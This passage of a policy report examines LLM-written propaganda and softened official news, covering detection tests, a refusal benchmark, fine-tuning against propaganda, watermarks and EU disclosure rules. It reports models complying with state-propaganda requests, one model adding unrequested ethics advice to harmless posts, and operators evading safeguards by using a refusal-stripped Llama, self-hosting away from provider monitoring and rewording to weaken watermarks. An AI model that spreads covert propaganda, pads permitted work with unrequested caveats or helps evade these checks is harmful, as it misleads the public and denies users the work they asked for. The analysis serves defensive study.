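They first measured the share of each article's sentences that contain a quotation, which averaged 0.11 for CopyCop and 0.32 for the mainstream press. A program that looks up words in a lexicon also rated the CopyCop articles as vaguer and more subjective. Its objectivity score, which compares factual details such as names, dates and amounts with signs of opinion, averaged 0.55 for CopyCop and 0.74 for the mainstream articles, and CopyCop scored lower on 19 of 20 topics. Three sentiment classifiers and a dictionary of emotional words all rated the CopyCop articles as more negative. According to one of the classifiers, the negativity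 increased towards the end of an article.

Other signs are visible only across many articles. Nearly 10% of the CopyCop articles shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of the mainstream ones. The LLM's leftover remarks appeared on 50 of the 84 sites but in only about 9% of the articles, so an analyst who checked one article at random would probably not find any.

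Icard and colleagues also used a rewriting test called RAIDAR. It relies on the idea that an LLM asked to improve a text will change less if an LLM wrote it, because the wording already fits the patterns that LLMs prefer. They measured the similarity between each article and its rewrite as

similarity = 1 − d / L

Here d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, and L is the length of the longer text. If L is 1,500 and d is 600, the similarity is 0.6.

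Seven LLMs each rewrote every article from both collections seven times, which took an average of 95.5 hours per LLM on a powerful processor. Five of them changed the CopyCop articles less than the mainstream ones, as the theory predicts. These five included all three versions of Llama that Recorded Future suspected the operators of using, but the largest gap came from Mistral, which nobody had suspected. Qwen showed no clear difference, and Gemma changed the CopyCop articles more. The test is therefore better evidence that some LLM wrote the articles than that Llama did.

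It also works poorly on single articles. With more than 5,000 texts, the difference between the collections was far too large to be due to chance, but it accounted for only about 2% of the variation between articles. Many mainstream and CopyCop articles must therefore have had similar scores.

The main weakness of the study, which Icard and colleagues acknowledge, is that the two collections differ in several ways. One is propaganda, apparently written by LLMs, and the other is mainstream news written by people. They also come from different publishers, and the CopyCop articles are shorter, with a median of 14 sentences against 18. Adding a collection of mainstream articles that an honest newsroom had rewritten with an LLM would help separate these causes. Without it, the lack of quotations could result from LLM rewriting, the shorter length of the articles or the operators' politics. The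 leaked checklist somewhat supports the last explanation, because it included an instruction to the LLM not to mention other media.

These signs might not appear in articles from Ouyang's loop, which would probably not be unusually negative. When Norland's trade ministry publishes a single statement about a round of talks, an analyst also has no network to search for repeated sentences or leftover instructions.

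### Honest editing

Many writers use LLMs for ordinary editing, which complicates all three tests. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of web pages contained text that an LLM had written or revised. Detectors treat light editing inconsistently. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on human-written research abstracts that an LLM had lightly refined. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them, depending on when they were published, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. These flags correctly detect LLM use, but they are false alarms when the goal is to determine whether a person wrote the text.

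A detector's verdict can depend on which LLM the writer used. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) tested Originality.AI, a commercial detector that had been 96% accurate on unpolished material. The detector recognised only 23% of human-written articles as human after GPT-4o had slightly polished them, compared with 90% after Claude Sonnet 4 had done the same.

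An editor could act only on the label "AI-generated", which would avoid most false alarms but miss many articles that an LLM had only reworded. To catch those, the editor would have to count "mixed" labels as well. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) measured GPTZero's false-positive rate on essays from before the release of ChatGPT. The rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted mixed labels and accepted less confident verdicts.

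If a fake-news detector associates a neutral tone with real news, removing emotive words makes an article more likely to pass as real, whether or not the writer is honest. Tests for slant have the most trouble telling steered news from ordinary editing, because some newsroom tools work much like the rewriting loop. *AutoJourn* (2026) describes a system in which a classifier finds biased sentences and a model rewrites them in neutral language. If a sentence is still not neutral enough, an LLM rewrites it again. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) finds that AI-powered web browsers also reduce political bias and negative emotion when they summarise news.

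If a Sudrian newspaper ran the "collapsed" report through such a tool, it might publish almost the same words as Norland's ministry. Readers who compared both versions with other reports would find them unusually mild, but nothing in the text would show that one editor wanted to be fair and the other wanted support for the minister. A note on how each used an LLM would help, but such notes are rare. In a sample of 200 newspaper articles that Pangram had flagged, Russell and colleagues found that only seven authors had disclosed using AI.

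## Which safeguards exist, and how well do they work?

Some safeguards keep an LLM from writing the text in the first place. A newspaper's note about its use of AI reaches readers only after publication, and removing the accounts that spread the text comes later still. How well these safeguards work depends on whether the publisher is open about its identity and whether the text is false or only slanted.

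In the Norland case, the publisher could be either the trade ministry or an intelligence service posing as a Sudrian newspaper, and the text could be either the mild but true report or one with an invented tariff deal. The table shows how far each safeguard covers these four combinations.

| Safeguard | Covert and false | Covert and slanted | Open and false | Open and slanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
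| Refusal by the model | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Monitoring by the provider | On its own service | On its own service | Rarely | No |
| Watermarks and signed records | Can show LLM use | Can show LLM use | Can show LLM use | Can show LLM use |
| EU disclosure rules | Apply, but easy to ignore | Apply, but easy to ignore | Apply unless an official reviews the text | Apply unless an official reviews the text |
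| Account removal by platforms | If discovered | If discovered | Rarely | No |
| Rules for a government's own use | No | No | Yes | Partly |

### Refusal by the model

In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) measured how often LLMs agree to promote claims from state propaganda. Their system collects about a million articles and posts a week from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. It extracts allegations that would do harm if widely believed, drops those that an automatic fact-check finds true, and draws 50 of the rest for each weekly test. The researchers gave 17 models from eight providers four requests per claim, ranging from a plain request for a social media post to one that cast the model as an influencer or campaigner. None of the requests mentioned the claim's source or whether it was true.

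Another LLM judged the responses, and its main verdict matched human judgement 92.3% of the time. A model's integrity score is the share of responses in which it neither repeated the claim at full strength nor made it worse. In July 2026, scores ranged from 9.3% to 91.0%, and model size didn't explain the differences. The table shows six of the 17 models. Its last column comes from a separate test with 50 harmless political claims, such as the fact that Finland and Sweden joined NATO.

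| Model | Integrity score | Made the claim worse | Toned the claim down | Complied with harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.8% | 0.5% | 20.0% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 74.7% | 0.7% | 13.7% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.5% | 0.0% | 35.4% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.4% | 4.2% | 4.6% | 96% |
| Ministral 14B | 9.3% | 62.2% | 6.9% | 96% |

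Claude Haiku 4.5 scored high partly because it is cautious about political posts in general. It failed on some of the harmless claims without refusing, because it added unrequested advice on journalistic ethics, which the judge counted as weakening the claim. Some Chinese models are cautious about criticism of China in particular. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with only 18% of requests about well-documented claims of this kind, such as the violent suppression of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Kimi K3 complied with 24%, and its provider's filter blocked 55 of the 200 requests outright. Newer models are not necessarily safer. Claude Opus 5 complied with 13.2% of the propaganda requests, while its predecessor complied with about 3%.

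Refusal offers some protection against false claims, but operators can choose which model to use. Anyone can download the Ministral models, which did worst, so Claude Haiku's refusals protect Sudrians only from operators who use that model. The tests were only in English, and Quelle and colleagues expect models to comply more often in other languages.

InfoOps Bench doesn't test models on softening true reports, and its scoring counts a toned-down claim in the model's favour. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time, but about a third of its responses raised its integrity score because they had removed most of the harm from the claim. That rule makes sense for an invented allegation about biological weapons, but in Ouyang's loop the LLM is supposed to tone the text down.

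A request to make the Norland report milder looks like ordinary editing because that is what such requests usually are. The rewritten report contains no false claim, and the request doesn't mention the deceptive part, which is the fake newspaper's name at the top of the page. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to newsrooms that want to remove biased language. Of the four requests in InfoOps Bench, the request for a rewrite had the lowest compliance rate and the direct request had the highest, so the word "rewrite" is not what gets the request accepted.

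Edits that change the facts of a past event should be easier to refuse. A model could ask whether the user plans to publish the text, or mark the result as hypothetical. But Ouyang mentions no refusals among the 39,508 rewrites in the single-edit test. The published totals include every rewrite, but a refusal could have been counted as an unsuccessful edit. Ouyang's instructions asked for a plausible alternative version, which a diplomatic planner could reasonably want.

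### Training against propaganda

Developers can also train a model to write less like a propagandist. Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, first asked three LLMs for propaganda on subjects taken from news articles. A classifier labelled 99% of the articles by GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 as propaganda, and 77% of those by Llama 3.1. Some other models refused, including other OpenAI models, both older and newer than GPT-4o. GPT-4o's rate stayed at 99% even when a general instruction not to produce propaganda preceded the request.

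They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 1,000 subjects, using a plain article and a propagandistic one for each. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate the plain articles. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both and teaches the model to prefer the plain one. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines the two aims in one quantity, which training makes as small as possible. In simplified form, with y⁺ for the plain article and y⁻ for the propagandistic one:

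L = −log P(y⁺) − λ log(r / (1 + r)), where r = odds(y⁺) / odds(y⁻)

The odds of a text are P / (1 − P), where P is the probability the model assigns to it. The first term rewards the model for making the plain article likely. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises the model if the propagandistic article is nearly as likely. This penalty is 0.69λ if the two articles have equal odds (r = 1) and 0.11λ if the plain article's odds are nine times the propagandistic article's.

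Jose and colleagues tested each version with requests for propaganda on 250 new subjects.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles classified as propaganda | Propaganda techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

Two human annotators read 50 articles from the ORPO version without knowing which model had written them. One classified 49 as free of propaganda and the other classified all 50 that way, so the improvement isn't just an artifact of the classifier.

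The techniques in the last column are name-calling, loaded language, appeals to fear, flag-waving, and exaggeration or minimisation. The mild Norland report would score close to zero before any training. Minimisation is on the list, but according to the researchers' error analysis, their detector is mainly good at recognising hyperbole. Training of this kind works against angry propaganda, whether covert or open. It may do nothing about calmly worded slant, and it could even make a model better at the measured tone that Ouyang's loop is meant to produce. Its effect also lasts only until someone retrains the model. CopyCop's operators already seem to use a version of Llama altered so that it doesn't refuse requests.

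### Monitoring by the provider

The company that runs an LLM can see what a user does over several weeks, while the model usually has access only to the current request. The large American providers forbid covert influence operations in their terms of use and close the accounts of users they catch. Quelle and colleagues cite reports by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft on state-backed misuse of AI.

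Monitoring can therefore catch the covert use of true texts, which refusal mostly can't. An account that softens one trade report looks like it belongs to an editor. But if it softens 200 of them for seven supposedly independent newspapers and then drafts a progress report for an unnamed superior, its purpose is fairly clear. The Russian operators OpenAI banned in October 2026 had used ChatGPT mainly to write such progress reports.

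The rewriting loop alone would be less conspicuous. The classifier can run on any computer, so the language model's provider sees only repeated requests to edit the same article. An honest newsroom tool that revises sentences until they are neutral would create the same pattern. A ministry that publishes under its own name generally wouldn't be breaking the rules on covert operations.

Account bans are good evidence that providers find some operations, but they don't show how many go unnoticed. They also can't stop an operator who runs a model on its own machines, because there is no account to close. Monitoring may have helped push operators such as CopyCop's onto their own servers, where providers don't receive their requests.

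### Watermarks and signed records

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in an LLM's choice of words. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding word divide the vocabulary into two halves each time the LLM picks a word, and the LLM slightly favours one half. Readers notice nothing, but a program with the key can count the words from the favoured half. If g of n words come from it, the program calculates

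z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

Unmarked text should contain about n/2 such words, and z is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds that. If 140 words of a 200-word article come from the favoured half, z is 5.7, and only about one unmarked article in 100 million would score as high by chance. The mild Norland report has 36 words. If 25 of them come from the favoured half, z is 2.3, and about one unmarked text in 70 would score as high. Watermarks therefore work poorly on short diplomatic statements.

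Rewording weakens the pattern, because the new words fall into either half by chance. If a copy editor replaces half the words in the 200-word article, the expected count drops from 140 to about 120, and z falls to 2.8. About one unmarked article in 350 would reach that score, which is too many for a newspaper to accuse someone on that evidence. A complete rewrite by a person, or by an LLM without a watermark, leaves hardly any of the pattern. Ouyang's loop wouldn't remove a watermark by itself, since a watermarked LLM would mark each new version.

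A signed content record is information attached to a file about who made it, when and with what tool. A digital signature protects the record and no longer matches if someone alters the content. According to PLMJ, a Portuguese law firm, the EU's code of practice on marking AI content includes signed and time-stamped metadata as well as watermarks that are hard to remove. Signed records suit photographs better than text, because anyone who copies the words of an article into another page leaves the record behind.

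Signed records are more useful for proving where a text came from. If Norland's ministry signs its statements, a Sudrian editor can check that a statement came from the ministry and that nobody has changed it since. This protects against forgeries, but not against false or slanted statements that the ministry wrote itself. Its signature would be equally valid on the version with the invented tariff deal.

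### The EU's rules on marking and disclosure

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output so that software can detect it as AI-generated or AI-altered. Organisations and professionals who use such a system to write or alter text that informs the public on matters of public interest, such as diplomacy, must also tell readers that AI wrote or altered it.

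The duty to tell readers began on 2 August 2026. The marking duty began the same day for new systems, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until 2 December, as the law firm Reed Smith (2026) explains. Providers must also make their watermark detection work across companies by 2 February 2027. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker. The marking duty has applied to most existing systems for only a few days, so there is no evidence yet of its effect.

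Whether a softened report needs a mark depends on how much the edit changed. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) aren't binding, but they are the fullest official reading of Article 50. They exempt grammar correction, minor polishing and translation, but require a mark for rewriting that changes "style, structure and meaning". The mild Norland report has a new style and structure but makes the same factual claims, so it is a borderline case. However, the guidelines exempt polishing only if it leaves the text's "messaging" unchanged. Norland's ministry ran the loop to change the message, so a mark is probably necessary.

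The duty to tell readers has a large exemption for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. The conditions are fairly strict:

- The reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, which includes checking the facts. A spell-check or a quick approval isn't enough.
- Review by another AI system doesn't count, so the loop's classifier can't serve as the reviewer.
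- The exemption lapses if an AI system makes a substantive change after the sign-off.
- Readers must be able to find out who is responsible and how to contact them.

The Commission gives, as one example, an AI-generated safety warning that a public official approves before release. By analogy, a ministry in the EU could publish the mild report of the talks without any notice once an official had checked it.

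For an open publisher, the exemption replaces a notice with a fact-check. This is an improvement if the text is false, because an official who compared it with the record of the talks would find that nobody had settled the tariff question. But a fact-check wouldn't catch slant, since every claim in the mild report would pass. The notice might not have done much either, because in the experiment on AI labels, people who knew that an LLM had written a message found it just as persuasive.

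The rules also apply to covert publishers. The guidelines cover publishers outside the EU who expect people in the EU to read the text. They also treat an organisation that develops an AI system for its own use as a provider, and free, open-source systems have no exemption from Article 50. By this reading, CopyCop's operators should be watermarking their propaganda, though they are unlikely to do so. A company that only releases a model for others to build on has no duty to mark text, though the Commission encourages it to add marks. The Act also excludes AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, which may exempt an intelligence service.

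The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out how companies can meet these duties. Six independent experts led the drafting, and signing is voluntary. Munch (2026) summarises the commitments in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Providers promise to make their marks as hard to remove as they can and to offer a detection tool whose results ordinary people can understand. Publishers promise to have a policy for human review, and media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures.

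About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026). The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba aren't on its list, and must comply with the Act in some other way if they offer their systems in the EU. The code covers marking text, not refusing to write it, so Mistral could sign despite its models' poor results on InfoOps Bench. Several Lithuanian and Greek news sites and Romania's central bank have signed the part for publishers, but no foreign ministry has.

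### Platforms and European institutions

Social media companies remove networks of fake accounts mainly because of how the accounts behave. Accounts that share registration details, post at the same moments or repeat each other's text look suspicious whether their posts are true or false, angry or calm. Removal can therefore stop the covert spread of a slanted report even when fact-checkers would find nothing false in it, but it doesn't apply to a ministry that posts under its own name.

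Companies often publish how many accounts they have removed, but this measures their effort more than the effect on readers. Removal does little to disrupt an operation such as Storm-1516, because it relies on disposable accounts, paid influencers and websites that no social media company controls.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create for elections and public debate. The European Commission expects the new marks to help these platforms find AI-generated text. But under the AI Act, a platform that only carries other people's content has no duty to label it, and the Commission only encourages platforms to preserve existing marks. The Digital Services Act mentions prominent labels for deceptive AI content as a way to reduce risk, but only for images, audio and video, so the measure does not cover the text of a news article.

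The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, also judges operations by their behaviour, so even a true story can count as foreign information manipulation. Its map of recurring channels gives platforms, journalists and governments a common list to watch, though it doesn't shut those channels down. Tracking channels is probably the best available approach to covert slant, because a network leaves much more evidence than an article does.

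### Rules for a government's own use

None of these safeguards does much about a ministry that openly publishes a true but slanted report. Perhaps none should, since governments are entitled to argue their case. A parliament or the ministry itself could still set rules for using a rewriting loop, and the EU's conditions for human review are a good starting point.

The most important rule would be to keep the text faithful to the record. A ministry should use edits that change facts only when planning, never in a text about a past event. An official should then check each claim in the final version against the notes of the talks. Comparing it with the previous version isn't enough, because a fact invented in the first edit would appear in both. An LLM could do a first check, but LLM judges miss too many small changes of meaning to be relied on for the final one.

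A named official should sign off on the text after the last automatic edit. Ouyang's loop already records every version and its label, so the ministry could archive the whole sequence with very little extra work. An auditor could then see that the minister's quotation had changed between the second and third versions, and ask why.

Disclosure is harder to get right. The label "Written with the help of AI" will soon be true of most official texts, and it omits what readers would most like to know, that the ministry chose the wording for its predicted reception. The AI Act doesn't require anyone to disclose that. A more useful notice might read, "We used software to choose the wording that readers were likely to receive best." Few press offices would want to publish this, and they could fairly object that human speechwriters have never had to disclose the same thing. As a compromise, they could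 publish the original draft next to the final text.

These rules would take few resources to apply, and they would deal with open falsehood better than with open slant. They are only proposals, and there is no record of use in a foreign ministry to judge them by. They depend on a government's willingness to limit itself, so they are likely to work best with governments that are already less inclined to slant the news.

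### What researchers publish

Ouyang's paper has no section on misuse, ethics or limitations. Its conclusion stresses the importance of transparency and accountability when people use AI in diplomacy, but it doesn't address whether the public should know that an official text has been rewritten with this method. The omission matters because a fake newspaper could use the same method as a foreign ministry.

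In a short ethics section, Jose and colleagues accept that their study might inform malicious actors, but argue that it would help them only slightly because the experiment was easy to do. They studied the LLMs in isolation instead of building a system that could plan and spread propaganda. They share their training data only on request, but printed their prompts so that others could reproduce the work. InfoOps Bench involves a similar compromise. Its public ranking puts pressure on providers whose models spread propaganda, but also shows operators which models to choose.

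Keeping Ouyang's algorithm secret would have achieved little, because researchers had already published similar loops for explaining classifiers, and a competent programmer could write one in an afternoon. A classifier trained on a particular audience is harder to replace, so researchers have most reason to withhold that part. Ouyang's paper describes the classifier's training only in outline, but this means outsiders can't check the results. Giving other researchers controlled access, as Jose and colleagues do with their data, is a reasonable compromise.

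Reviewers could also ask authors to disclose more about their work. A paper that offers a tool for changing public sentiment should describe who might misuse it and how. It should also report how many rewritten texts kept the facts, what plain rewording achieved as a control, and whether any real readers responded. Authors could share a sample of original and rewritten articles with people working on detection, who have few realistic examples to learn from.

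An ethics section won't deter a determined operator, and it is hard to find out whether one has ever prevented misuse. Accurate claims might do more to prevent it. For example, Ouyang's success rate would probably attract fewer press offices and covert operators if the abstract included the fact that no reader had seen the edited articles.
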